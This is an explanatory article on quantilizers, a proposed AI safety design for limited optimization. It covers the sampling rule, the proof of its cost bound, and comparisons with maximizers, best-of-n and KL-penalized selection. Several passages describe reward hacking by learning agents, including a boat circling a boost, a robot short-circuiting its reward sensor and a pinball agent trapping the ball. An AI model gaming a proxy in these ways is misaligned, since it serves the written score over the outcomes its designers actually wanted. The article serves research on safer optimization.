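# Why a quantilizer's safety bound depends on random sampling

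## What a quantilizer is and what its guarantee says

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent that pursues a goal, but not as hard as it can. The agent starts from a range of actions that its designers trust, such as those a human might take in its place. It ranks them by how well they serve the goal, then picks one at random from the top of the ranking, say the best tenth. A theorem shows that an agent drawing from the best tenth causes, on average, at most ten times as much of any harm the stated goal fails to mention as someone drawing from the whole trusted range.

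Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), came up with the idea. *Quantilization*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong, lists her post about it under 28 September 2015. Her paper, "Quantilizers: A safer alternative to maximizers for limited optimization", later appeared at a workshop of the AAAI-16 conference. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, includes the abstract.

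### The trouble with maximizing

The usual model of an ideal agent is the expected utility maximizer. It uses a utility function to give every outcome a number, then takes the action whose outcomes score highest on average. But people have to supply the utility function, and they may leave out things they care about. Taylor's example is an agent that trades on the stock market and has a utility function that counts only money. If the most profitable plan would also crash the market, the agent picks that plan, because the crash doesn't affect the score.

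There is reason to expect an omission like this to do harm systematically, not only by bad luck. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, a system that optimizes it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. Whenever the optimizer can gain a little more of what the objective measures by giving up a lot of what it leaves out, it will do so.

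Small cases of this are easy to find. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coastrunners and maximized its score by circling one boost forever instead of finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were supposed to evolve fast walking grew long legs and fell over. These cases harmed nobody, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a much more capable system with real resources. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues formally that unless the designers convey an astronomical number of bits about what they want, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the resulting proxy will bring about catastrophe. It also finds that with tight enough limits on the agent's capabilities, even a crude proxy can improve on the present state of the world.

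Taylor's proposal limits how the agent chooses its actions, whatever its capabilities. A similar but older idea is satisficing, which means settling for any action that is good enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it for AI systems but acknowledged a flaw, which Taylor and her co-authors illustrate with paperclips. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9 per cent probability, the first plan it considers may be to make as many as is physically possible, which would meet the threshold. A satisficer may take this extreme action because the threshold doesn't determine which of the acceptable actions it chooses. A quantilizer also specifies how the action is chosen, using a random draw in which strange actions have little weight.

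### The selection rule

The definition uses an action set, three functions on it and one number. The action set, A, contains everything the agent could do in a given situation. An action may be a single move or a complete plan.

The base distribution, γ, assigns a probability γ(a) to each action a. In Taylor's main illustration, γ(a) is the probability that a human would perform a. The proxy utility, U, gives each action a score U(a) based on the objective the designers wrote down. If an action's results are uncertain, U(a) is the average score over the possible results.

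For each action a, the cost c(a) is the harm that U leaves out. Nobody knows the cost function c; if the designers knew it, they would build it into U. The theory assumes only that c is never negative. One can, for example, take c(a) to be how much worse the action leaves the world than doing nothing would, by the designers' true values, or zero if it leaves the world no worse.

Finally, q is a number greater than 0 and at most 1 that sets what share of the base distribution is eligible. An agent with a given q is called a q-quantilizer.

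To choose, the agent sorts the actions by U from best to worst and goes down the list, adding up their base probabilities until the sum reaches q. The actions it has passed are eligible. It draws one of them at random, in proportion to γ. Writing Q for the probabilities with which the agent acts:

Q(a) = γ(a)/q if a lies within the top fraction q

Q(a) = 0 if a lies below it

Dividing by q makes the probabilities add up to 1 again, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability. When several actions tie at the cut-off, Carey orders them arbitrarily, while *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) splits the remaining probability among them in proportion to the base distribution. The guarantee holds with either method.

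"The top tenth" means a tenth of the probability, which need not be a tenth of the actions. Suppose there are a million bizarre plans with enormous proxy utility, and a human would choose one of them only once in a billion decisions. These plans rank highest, but together they have only a billionth of the probability. A 0.1-quantilizer chooses one of them once in a hundred million decisions.

At q = 1, every action is eligible, so Q equals γ and the agent imitates the base distribution. As q shrinks towards 0, the eligible part narrows to the best of the actions that have nonzero probability under γ, and the agent becomes a maximizer over those actions. MIRI describes the agent at intermediate values of q as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

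Human behaviour can be a useful guide even when humans wrote the faulty objective, because it may still avoid failures that the objective doesn't mention. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 forum post, argues that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out mistakes that he or she often makes. For example, a trader who forgets to write "do not crash the market" does not usually crash markets.

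### The guarantee

For every cost function c that is never negative, a q-quantilizer satisfies

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c] / q

The left side is the agent's expected cost, which is the sum of each action's cost multiplied by the probability Q(a) that the agent performs it. Replacing Q(a) with γ(a) gives the expected cost of drawing an action from the base distribution, and the right side is that expected cost divided by q. Both expectations are over the random draw of an action, and each action's cost is the same on both sides. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times.

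The inequality holds for every non-negative cost function, so the designers do not have to know which costs they forgot. The proof uses only the fact that no action is more than 1/q times as likely under Q as under γ, which Carey states as a lemma. A selection rule's probability ratio is the largest factor by which it makes any action more likely than γ does. Taylor also showed that no strategy that meets the same cost constraint has higher expected proxy utility than quantilizing.

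Carey's version of the theorem splits true performance into the explicit reward U and an implicit reward that nobody wrote down. If the implicit reward is never positive and the demonstrators lose at most k through it on average, the quantilizer's expected true performance is at least E_Q[U] − k/q. Lowering q raises E_Q[U], because the agent draws from better-scoring actions, but it also raises the possible loss, k/q. With k = 1, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that possible loss from 10 to 100, so the guarantee improves only if E_Q[U] rises by more than 90.

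The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm. Ten times a tiny expected harm is still small, but if the base distribution is dangerous, the bound is high and the guarantee is of little use. Much of the practical difficulty is therefore in choosing the base distribution. Taylor and colleagues say it is hard to find one that is safe to sample from and whose top 1 per cent will also probably solve the task. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a long essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, asks where trusted distributions would come from. It also warns that people may be tempted to keep adjusting the parameter towards harder optimization, because this seems to improve performance, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly all at once.

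The guarantee also depends on costs never being negative. Suppose ordinary actions often do great unmeasured harm and often do great unmeasured good, so that the two cancel on average. Picking from the top tenth by U may keep the harmful actions and exclude the good ones. Carey shows that if the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no performance guarantee.

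The inequality also covers only one decision. An agent that quantilizes twice at q = 0.1, independently each time, can make a pair of actions 100 times as likely as the base distribution does. If the harm comes from the combination, a factor of 10 no longer bounds it. MIRI's announcement lists repeated games among the settings where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

### A thousand actions, one of them harmful

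Suppose an agent has 1,000 possible actions, each with base probability γ(a) = 1/1,000, and no two have the same proxy utility. With q = 0.1, the agent takes the actions with the highest proxy utility until their base probabilities add up to 0.1, which requires exactly 100 actions. Each of these has probability Q(a) = (1/1,000)/0.1 = 1/100. The other 900 have probability 0.

One of the 1,000 actions causes 1,000 units of harm, and the other 999 cause none. Neither the agent nor its designers can tell which action is harmful, even from the proxy utility.

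Someone who drew from the base distribution would hit the harmful action once in 1,000 draws, so the base expected cost is 1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1. The guaranteed ceiling is 1/0.1 = 10. For the quantilizer itself everything depends on whether the harmful action made it into the top 100:

| Where the harmful action ranks | Probability that the quantilizer takes it | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 100 eligible actions | 1/100 | 10 |
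| Among the other 900 | 0 | 0 |

If the harmful action is eligible, the expected harm is exactly 10, the ceiling. This is an average over draws. The agent does no harm in 99 draws out of 100 and the full 1,000 in the remaining one. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point with the example of a large heap containing one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe.

If harm were unrelated to rank, the harmful action would be eligible one time in ten, and the expected cost averaged over that uncertainty would again be 1, the same as under the base distribution. But harm and rank can be related. The market crash was dangerous precisely because it was profitable, and a harmful action of that sort will rank near the top. Even then, the expected cost is at most 10.

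The guarantee allows more harm when the base distribution is worse. If 50 of the 1,000 actions are harmful, each with a cost of 1,000, the base expected cost rises to 50 and the ceiling to 500. If all 50 rank in the top 100, the quantilizer does serious harm half the time without breaking the guarantee.

### What could take the place of the draw

Taylor's rule calls for a random draw, but real systems may do something else. Carey built approximate quantilizers for three simulated tasks by training neural networks to imitate the human demonstrations that scored best on the proxy. They beat the pure optimizers in all three tasks but clearly beat plain imitation in only one, in which a one-legged figure hops forward. In that task, the agent used the average of the movements its network predicted for each joint instead of drawing a movement at random. This result is evidence for imitating the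 better demonstrations, but it doesn't test the theorem, which is about an agent that samples from Q.

Carey's averaging rule is deterministic, meaning it always returns the same action in the same situation. The issue is subtler in ordinary software. Most programs that appear to choose at random use a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic algorithm that expands a short starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. Anyone who knows the seed and the algorithm can compute the whole sequence in advance.

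In the example with 1,000 actions, a designer could replace the random draw with a fixed rule, such as always taking the action with the highest proxy utility, as a maximizer would, or always taking the fiftieth-ranked action. The agent could also keep drawing, but from a generator whose seed somebody can predict. Each of these replacements leaves the list of 100 eligible actions unchanged and affects only how the agent picks from it.

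## Where the proof uses the random draw

Whether a substitute for the random draw keeps the guarantee depends on how the proof uses the draw. The proof has three lines, and only one of them involves how the agent picks an action.

### The proof

For every action a, the quantilizer's probability has a cap:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Multiply both sides by the action's cost:

Q(a) · c(a) ≤ γ(a) · c(a)/q

Then add up over all actions, which gives the guarantee:

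E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q

The cap follows almost directly from the definition. An action above the cut-off has probability γ(a)/q, and an action below it has probability 0. Only the action that straddles the cut-off needs an argument, which Carey supplies. Suppose the actions above it have a total base probability of 0.08, its own base probability is 0.05, and q is 0.1. The agent needs another 0.02 to reach 0.1, so it takes this action with probability 0.02/0.1 = 0.2, which is below the cap of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. In general, the straddling action has at least as much base probability as the agent still needs to reach q, so its probability never exceeds the cap.

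The other two lines are arithmetic and hold for any set of probabilities, so the guarantee depends on randomness only through the cap. In the example with 1,000 actions, the cap is 0.01 per action, so the agent has to spread its probability over at least 100 actions. A program that always returns the fiftieth-ranked action gives that action probability 1, which is 100 times the cap.

The proof does not use the proxy utility U. Ranking actions by U makes the agent useful, but its safety comes from the length of the list and the random draw. An agent that drew from the bottom tenth of the ranking would therefore have the same guarantee. Even if an enemy who knew which action was harmful chose the list of 100, the expected cost would be 1,000 × 1/100 = 10, which is still within the ceiling.

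### What the proof assumes

Costs must not be negative because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Suppose one of the 1,000 actions, ranked below the top 100, does 1,000 units of unmeasured good, a cost of −1,000. This makes the base expected cost and the ceiling both 0. If the harmful action is in the top 100, the quantilizer's expected cost is still 10.

Carey extends Taylor's theorem to cases where the unmeasured good has a limit. If no action has a cost below −m, adding m to every cost makes them all non-negative. The proof then goes through, and subtracting m again gives

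E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q + m(1 − q)/q

With a base expected cost of 1, q = 0.1 and m = 1, the ceiling rises from 10 to 19. With m = 1,000, it rises to 9,010, which is too high to be useful in the example.

The bound also depends on accurate probabilities. The γ in the cap must be the distribution that people trust, but designers usually have only an estimate of it. If the estimate gives a harmful action three times its true probability, a 0.1-quantilizer may take that action up to 30 times as often as a human would. Q must also describe the agent's actual behavior. If faulty sampling then doubles the action's probability, that limit rises to 60 times. Carey's trained agents were vulnerable to both kinds of error because they learned from a sample of demonstrations, without access to the distribution behind them, and their networks only approximated Q.

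Finally, the cost of an action must not depend on whether the agent has drawn it, because the same c(a) appears on both sides of the inequality. The cost can be unknown or even random, provided that its randomness is independent of the draw. Suppose a rival sees which action the agent draws, or predicts it from the random seed, and then arranges for that action to crash the market. Only one action in 1,000 is harmful at any time, and a human who chose independently would still take it once in 1,000 decisions, but the agent now takes it every time and does 1,000 units of harm.

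### The converse

Taylor shows that no condition looser than the cap is enough. Suppose some rule takes an action a* with probability Q(a*) greater than γ(a*)/q. Let the cost be 1/γ(a*) for that action and 0 for all the others. The expected cost under the base distribution is then γ(a*) × 1/γ(a*) = 1. Under the rule it is Q(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q, so the bound fails.

The bound therefore holds for every non-negative cost function exactly when the rule's probability ratio is at most 1/q. The running example uses Taylor's construction, with a harmful action that has base probability 0.001 and cost 1/0.001 = 1,000.

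The same fact appears in information theory. Kurri, Kosut and Sankar (2022), in *A Variational Formula for Infinity-Rényi Divergence with Applications to Information Leakage*, study how much can be learned about one random quantity from another. They compare a non-negative function's expected values under any two distributions, and show that the largest ratio any such function can produce equals the largest ratio between the probabilities themselves. (The logarithm of this ratio is the Rényi divergence of order infinity.) The paper isn't about agents, but this equation implies both the quantilizer's guarantee and its converse.

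The converse also explains the quantilizer's form. Suppose designers want the most expected proxy utility from an agent that meets the bound for every cost function. By the converse, no action may have probability above γ(a)/q. The best they can do is give the top-ranked action its maximum probability, then do the same for the next one, and so on until the total reaches 1. That happens when the base probabilities of these actions add up to q, and the result is a q-quantilizer. Taylor therefore didn't need to assume the randomness, because it follows from requiring the bound to hold for every cost function.

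For any particular cost function, the ceiling may be higher than necessary. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) shows by how much. If the probability of any outcome can be multiplied by at most η, and the probabilities must still add up to 1, the highest possible expected cost is the average over the costliest 1/η of outcomes, which financial analysts call the conditional value at risk. For a 0.1-quantilizer, η is 10, so its expected cost can't exceed the average over the costliest tenth of the base distribution.

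In the running example, the costliest tenth of actions consists of the harmful action and 99 harmless ones. Their average cost is 10, which equals the ceiling. If instead 200 actions cost 5 units each and the rest cost nothing, the base expected cost is still 1 and the ceiling is still 10, but the costliest tenth averages only 5. If every action costs 1 unit, the costliest tenth averages 1. The average equals the ceiling when all the harm lies within a fraction q of the base distribution, as it does with rare disasters.

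### Any strategy has an effective q

An agent does not have to be a quantilizer for this analysis to apply. Carey takes an arbitrary strategy S, which performs each action with probability S(a), and assigns it a value of q:

effective q = the smallest value of γ(a)/S(a) among the actions that S uses

Here q is 1 divided by the largest ratio of an action's probability under S to its probability under γ. In Carey's version of Taylor's optimality theorem, S's guarantee is no better than that of a quantilizer with this q. If the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k and there is no unmeasured good, there is a hidden loss under which S gets at most E_Q[U] − k/q, which is the amount the quantilizer is guaranteed. The proof puts the whole loss on the action whose ratio is largest. S can't make up for this with a higher expected proxy utility, because the quantilizer already has the highest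 that the cap on the ratio permits.

In the running example, every action has base probability 0.001, so the effective q depends only on the probability of the agent's likeliest action:

| How the agent chooses | Probability of its likeliest action | Effective q | Ceiling on expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws from all 1,000 actions | 0.001 | 1 | 1 |
| Draws from the top 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 |
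| Takes the top-ranked action 5% of the time, otherwise draws from all 1,000 | 0.051 | 0.02 | 51 |
| Tosses a coin between two actions | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 |
| Always takes the same action | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The agent in the third row has a ceiling five times that of the 0.1-quantilizer, even though it imitates the base distribution 95 per cent of the time, because it gives one action so much extra probability. A quantilizer with the same ceiling as this agent would get far more proxy utility, because it would draw from roughly the top 20 actions every time.

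### When a deterministic rule meets the bound

A deterministic rule gives a single action probability 1, so its effective q is the base probability of that action. The rule therefore satisfies the bound for all costs only if the action it picks has γ(a) ≥ q. In the running example, no action meets this condition, whatever its rank, because each has a base probability of 0.001 and q is 0.1.

Some fixed rules also satisfy the bound. If human traders would buy an index fund in 3 decisions out of 10, an agent that always buys the fund has at most 10/3 times their expected cost, with no random draw. But this guarantee holds because people already buy the fund often, which leaves the agent little room to improve on them. At q = 0.1, an action needs a base probability of at least 0.1 to qualify, so at most ten actions can, and there may be none.

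When an action is a complete plan, usually no single action has a high base probability. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and at each step a human takes the usual course with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The most likely plan, which takes the usual course at every step, has a base probability of 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. An agent that always followed this plan could have about 170 times the base expected cost.

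A fixed rule's bound gets worse as the actions are described more finely. If the 1,000 actions become a million equally likely ones, the fixed rule's bound rises from 1,000 times the base expected cost to a million times, while the 0.1-quantilizer's bound stays at 10 times. If the actions form a continuous range, such as the angles of a steering wheel, a base distribution that spreads smoothly over the range gives each exact action probability 0. No deterministic rule then has a finite bound, because the one action it picks can be arbitrarily costly without raising the base expected cost.

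Carey points out that this also affects a common way of combining imitation with optimization, in which an algorithm takes the action with the highest weighted sum of reward and resemblance to the demonstrations. Like a quantilizer, the algorithm compromises between the two aims, but it settles on one action, so in a continuous setting its possible loss has no limit. As far as Carey knew in 2019, all published algorithms that mixed the two aims were variations on such a weighted sum. Their designers did not intend them to cope with errors in the reward function.

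When actions are continuous, a quantilizer keeps its bound because the cap can apply to sets of actions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the largest ratio of one distribution's probability to another's, over all sets, equals the largest ratio of their densities, ignoring exceptions with probability 0. A q-quantilizer's density is at most 1/q times the base distribution's everywhere, so it picks a steering angle in any given range at most 1/q times as often as a human driver would.

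All of these results against deterministic rules depend on the words "for every cost function", which include cost functions that concentrate harm on a single action. Real harm is arguably seldom so concentrated. If one steering angle sends the car off the road, its neighbours probably do too, and a human who avoids the accident must be avoiding the whole range. Suppose the 1,000 actions lie along a line and harm always affects at least 100 neighbouring actions equally. With a base expected cost of 1, no action can then cost more than 10, so any fixed choice stays within the quantilizer's ceiling. This is a good reason not to give the infinite bound too much weight. But designers would have to know something about the shape of a harm they forgot to write down, and the harm would not be spread this way if one rare, exact sequence of trades crashed a market.

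A rule that doesn't satisfy the bound may still do no harm. In the running example, 999 of the 1,000 actions are harmless, and a program that always takes one of those causes no damage. But its designers can't be sure of that unless they know which action is harmful. The quantilizer's bound holds whichever action it is, even if an opponent who knew the rule chose which one would be harmful.

### What the bound says about a single draw

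The guarantee limits an average, but people who run the agent once will also want to know how likely a disaster is. To find out, let B be any set of harmful actions, and count a cost of 1 for each action in B and 0 for the rest. The expected cost is then simply the probability of landing in B, and the theorem gives

Q(B) ≤ γ(B)/q

If a human would take one of the harmful actions once in 1,000 decisions, a 0.1-quantilizer takes one at most once in 100. If the harmful actions make up a tenth of the base distribution, the limit is a probability of 1, so the quantilizer could take one every time.

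Sometimes designers can estimate only the average harm of the base distribution and not how often it does something terrible. Markov's inequality helps here. It says that a non-negative quantity reaches t or more with probability at most its average divided by t. Combined with the guarantee, this gives

probability of a cost of t or more ≤ E_γ[c]/(q · t)

In the running example, the chance of a cost of 1,000 is at most 1/(0.1 × 1,000) = 1 per cent, which is the exact chance if the harmful action is eligible. For a cost of 100 or more, the inequality gives a limit of 10 per cent, although the true chance is still 1 per cent. The limit on Q(B) gives 1 per cent in both cases, so it is useful to estimate how often actions drawn from the base distribution cause serious harm.

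The chance of harm grows with the number of decisions. Suppose the agent makes 100 separate decisions like the one in the example, each with a fresh draw and a harmful action among the eligible ones. The chance that it causes harm at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for someone drawing from the base distribution. The expected total harm is 1,000 for the agent and 100 for the base distribution, so the agent stays within its factor of 10 even though it will probably cause harm at least once.

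When the accident happens, the agent does 1,000 units of harm, a hundred times the ceiling. The theorem still holds, because it limits only the average harm across all the actions the agent might have drawn. Suppose a quantilizer happens to draw the fiftieth-ranked action, while another program always takes that action. The consequences are the same, including any harm. The difference is that the quantilizer had a 99 per cent chance of choosing another action.

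## Picking the top-ranked action instead

The simplest replacement for the random draw is to take the top-ranked action, a*, every time. The agent's expected cost is then just c(a*), and its effective q, as for any deterministic rule, is the base probability of the action it picks, so

c(a*) ≤ E_γ[c] / γ(a*)

The factor 1/q becomes 1/γ(a*), which is 1,000 instead of 10 in the running example. If the harmful action ranks first, the agent does 1,000 units of harm at every decision.

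If a million bizarre plans share one billionth of the base probability, each has about 10^-15, so an agent that always takes the best of them could cause 10^15 times the base expected harm. Ordinary maximizers also consider actions that no human would ever take. Carey proves that an agent has no finite bound on its expected harm if it gives any probability to such an action, because the action's harm adds nothing to the base expected harm.

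These are worst cases. If harm is unrelated to rank, the harmful action ranks first one time in 1,000, so the maximizer's expected cost is 1, the same as the quantilizer's. If the harmful action is in the top 100, the quantilizer's expected cost is 10, and the maximizer's is 1,000 times the chance that the harmful action ranks first. The maximizer then does worse if that chance is more than 1 in 100.

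### Why errors gather at the top

Goodhart's law gives a general reason to expect this. A measure that tracks what people want tends to stop tracking it when they optimize for it. Suppose designers test the proxy utility on actions from the base distribution and find that it overstates the actions' true value by 1 unit on average. In the running example, the proxy could then be exactly right about 999 actions and 1,000 units too high for the last one. The test therefore gives designers very little information about any single rare action, and the error raises the overrated action's rank.

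If an opponent can choose any true values consistent with the test, the best guarantee comes from a quantilizer with some value of q, or from doing nothing if that guarantee is below zero.

Overestimated actions tend to rank highest even without an opponent. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

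The top-ranked action can still be a good choice when the proxy overestimates its value. Suppose the true values of 1,000 actions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds independent errors with the same distribution. The top-ranked action's proxy score then averages about 4.6. Half of that is error, so its true value averages about 2.3, compared with about 1.2 for a random pick from the top 100.

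The result reverses if the proxy mistakenly adds 20 units to one action's score, regardless of that action's true value. That action almost always ranks first, and its true value averages 0. The quantilizer picks it once in 100 decisions and still averages about 1.2. The random draw is most useful when the proxy's errors are rare and large.

### Penalizing unusual actions

A designer might try to keep a maximizer close to ordinary behaviour by making it maximize U(a) + λ log γ(a), where λ sets how strongly to penalize rare actions. Carey's objection to weighted sums applies here too. The agent still settles on one action, so its factor is still 1 divided by that action's base probability. In the running example, the penalty doesn't change which action the agent picks, because it lowers every score by the same amount.

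When base probabilities differ, the penalty steers the agent only weakly away from rare actions. An action with a base probability of one in a million loses 6.9λ more than an action with a base probability of one in 1,000, but for the same base expected cost, it could do 1,000 times as much harm. A proxy error of 7λ in the rarer action's favour is enough to cancel the difference in penalty.

With a very large λ, the agent ignores the proxy U and always takes the most probable action, much as a language model under greedy decoding always adds the most likely next word or word fragment. No deterministic rule has a lower factor, but the factor was still about 170 in the 100-step task described earlier, and the agent also loses the proxy's guidance. In the running example, all the actions are equally probable, so the factor is again 1,000.

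A similar penalty works much better when it applies to a whole distribution. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent's distribution is from γ by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues note that the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence is a distribution proportional to γ(a) · exp(U(a)/λ). An agent that follows this distribution has to choose its action at random. If U lies between 0 and 1, no action becomes more than exp(1/λ) times as likely as under γ, so λ = 0.44 keeps the factor below 10. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* limits capability in a similar way, with a soft constraint that keeps the agent's distribution near a uniform one.

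### Best-of-n

Best-of-n takes the top-ranked action from a small random sample. The agent draws n candidates from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest proxy utility. To return an action, it must first have drawn it. Each draw produces action a with probability γ(a), and the chance that at least one of the n draws does so is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound:

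probability of returning a ≤ n · γ(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, and best-of-10 has the same ceiling as a 0.1-quantilizer. The argument also works for sets of actions, so the bound survives when actions are continuous. In the running example, with the harmful action ranked first:

| n | Probability of returning the harmful action | Expected cost | Ceiling |
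|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 95 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 632 | 1,000 |

By n = 10,000 the agent is a maximizer in all but name.

Best-of-10 is less efficient than the 0.1-quantilizer. It returns an action from outside the top 100 about 35 per cent of the time, and its choices rank about 91st on average, compared with 50th for the quantilizer. Its advantage is that it only needs samples. Nobody can rank every reply that a language model might give, but drawing ten and scoring them is easy.

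*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also gives a bound from Beirami and colleagues, under which the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base distribution is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for n = 10. KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low while one rare action becomes much more likely. The union bound is therefore more useful for limiting harm.

The union bound relies on the agent drawing new candidates for each decision. Suppose a designer draws ten candidates once, stores them and has the agent pick the best one every time. Before the draw, the chance that the top-ranked action gets into the pool is still about 1 per cent. After the draw, the agent is deterministic, and its factor is 1 divided by the base probability of the winning action, or 1,000. If the top-ranked action is harmful, the stored pool gives a 1 per cent chance of 100,000 units of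 harm over 100 decisions. With a new pool each time, the total would almost never exceed 5,000. Anyone who sees the stored pool can also predict the agent's action.

### Two early studies

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the highest possible reading. The paper's version of a quantilizer explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

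This provably works well if corrupt states are rare and good ones are plentiful. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the theorem assumes, for example, that at least half the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, the recommended threshold is about 0.97. At least 3 per cent of states have a true reward that high, so an eligible state has about a 3 per cent chance of being corrupt. On average the agent falls about 0.06 short of the best possible reward, while an agent that maximizes observed reward can lose nearly all of it.

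Everitt and colleagues also simulated a grid of 25 tiles, running each agent 100 times. Goal tiles gave a reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. The quantilizing agent averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold. Its results varied a lot between runs, presumably because it drew only one tile per run and stayed on the corrupt tile if it drew that one.

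Another kind of randomness helped much less. A softmax agent, which chooses each move with a probability that rises exponentially with the move's estimated value, averaged a true reward of only 0.11. Everitt and colleagues explain this with an example in which one action leads to a good state and many others lead to a corrupt one. Choosing randomly among the actions usually leads to the corrupt state, whereas choosing randomly between the two states leads to the good one half the time. In Taylor's terms, a uniform distribution over actions is a poor base distribution here because it makes the corrupt state likely.

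Carey's 2019 experiments used 901 recordings of human play for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The reported results cover values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with an imitator that learned from all the recordings and with a reinforcement learner that maximized the proxy.

| Task | Proxy | What the designer wanted | What the maximizer did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
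|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Reach the finish line quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Stay upright and move forward | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | Somewhat worse |

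The pattern doesn't match the theory. The quantilizers did best in Hopper, but they had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could never be positive. The amount of data may be part of the reason, since at q = 0.01 a quantilizer had about 38 recordings to learn from in Hopper and only about 4 in Video Pinball. Plain imitation also avoided the maximizers' failures in all three tasks, so the results support staying close to human behaviour more clearly than they support quantilizing.

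### Greedy and random selection since 2025

Newer experiments compare the two kinds of selection more directly, mostly using best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one prompt with a small language model. They made the proxy accurate except at the top of the ranking, where a higher score meant a worse response. They compared best-of-n with soft best-of-n, which also draws n candidates but picks one at random, favouring high scores. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5 per cent of responses, soft best-of-n got about 10 per cent more true reward once n reached about 50. A sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one misjudged response.

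Khalaf and colleagues needed a sample of true rewards to find the right amount of randomness, and designers don't have one when they don't know what they forgot. Their tests with trained reward models showed that ordinary best-of-n also avoids the decline if n is small enough. The union bound suggests why the size of the pool matters so much. Both methods can only return a candidate they have drawn, so the bound on the chance of returning a bad one includes a factor of n in both cases. Randomizing the final choice can make a bad candidate less likely to win, but drawing fewer candidates lowers the bound.

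*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n gets worse beyond a certain n when the proxy is accurate only on average over the base model's responses, which is much the same assumption as in the Goodhart argument. The paper's alternative accepts or rejects candidates at random in a way that discourages large probability ratios, and its performance doesn't fall as n grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the alternative's accuracy did not decline.

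Robots show a similar effect. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, had a robot policy propose 75 short action sequences at a time and scored them with a physics simulator that contained deliberate errors. They ran 60 simulated tasks ten times each and counted how often the robot finished without breaking a safety rule:

| Error in the simulator | Top-scoring candidate | Best random setting |
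|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in predicted positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Random selection also reduced safety violations in all three cases. These gains are modest. Each percentage has a margin of error of more than 3 points, and the best setting varied with the type of error. Taking the top-scoring candidate was still slightly better than no selection, which gave 43.8 per cent.

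Khattar and colleagues also tried discarding every candidate that the simulator predicted would be unsafe and choosing the top-ranked candidate from the rest. Under position noise, across the same set of decisions, this rule chose an unsafe action 95 times with pools of 5 and 161 times with pools of 75. With a larger pool, the top-ranked candidate was more likely to be an unsafe action that the simulator had wrongly predicted to be safe.

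*Swiss-Knife* (2026) looks at how sensitive each method is to small errors. If two candidates score 0.80 and 0.79, an error of just over 0.005 in each score can change which one a greedy rule picks. Under softmax selection, the probabilities change gradually as the error grows.

Other results favour greedy selection. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, tested two ways of choosing from 128 responses with a KL penalty. The deterministic method takes the single best response, which amounts to maximizing U(a) + λ log γ(a). The other method draws at random and has a worst-case guarantee against limited errors in the proxy. A separate reward model compared each method with ordinary best-of-n. On a set of general instructions, the deterministic method won 26 to 50 per cent of comparisons, depending on the proxy, and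 the random method won 5 to 28 per cent.

With three of the five proxies, the random version did worse than picking a response without scoring. A likely reason is that it weighted the candidates by the model's probabilities, which the model had already used to sample them. This counts against the method tested, but a quantilizer applies the base distribution only once.

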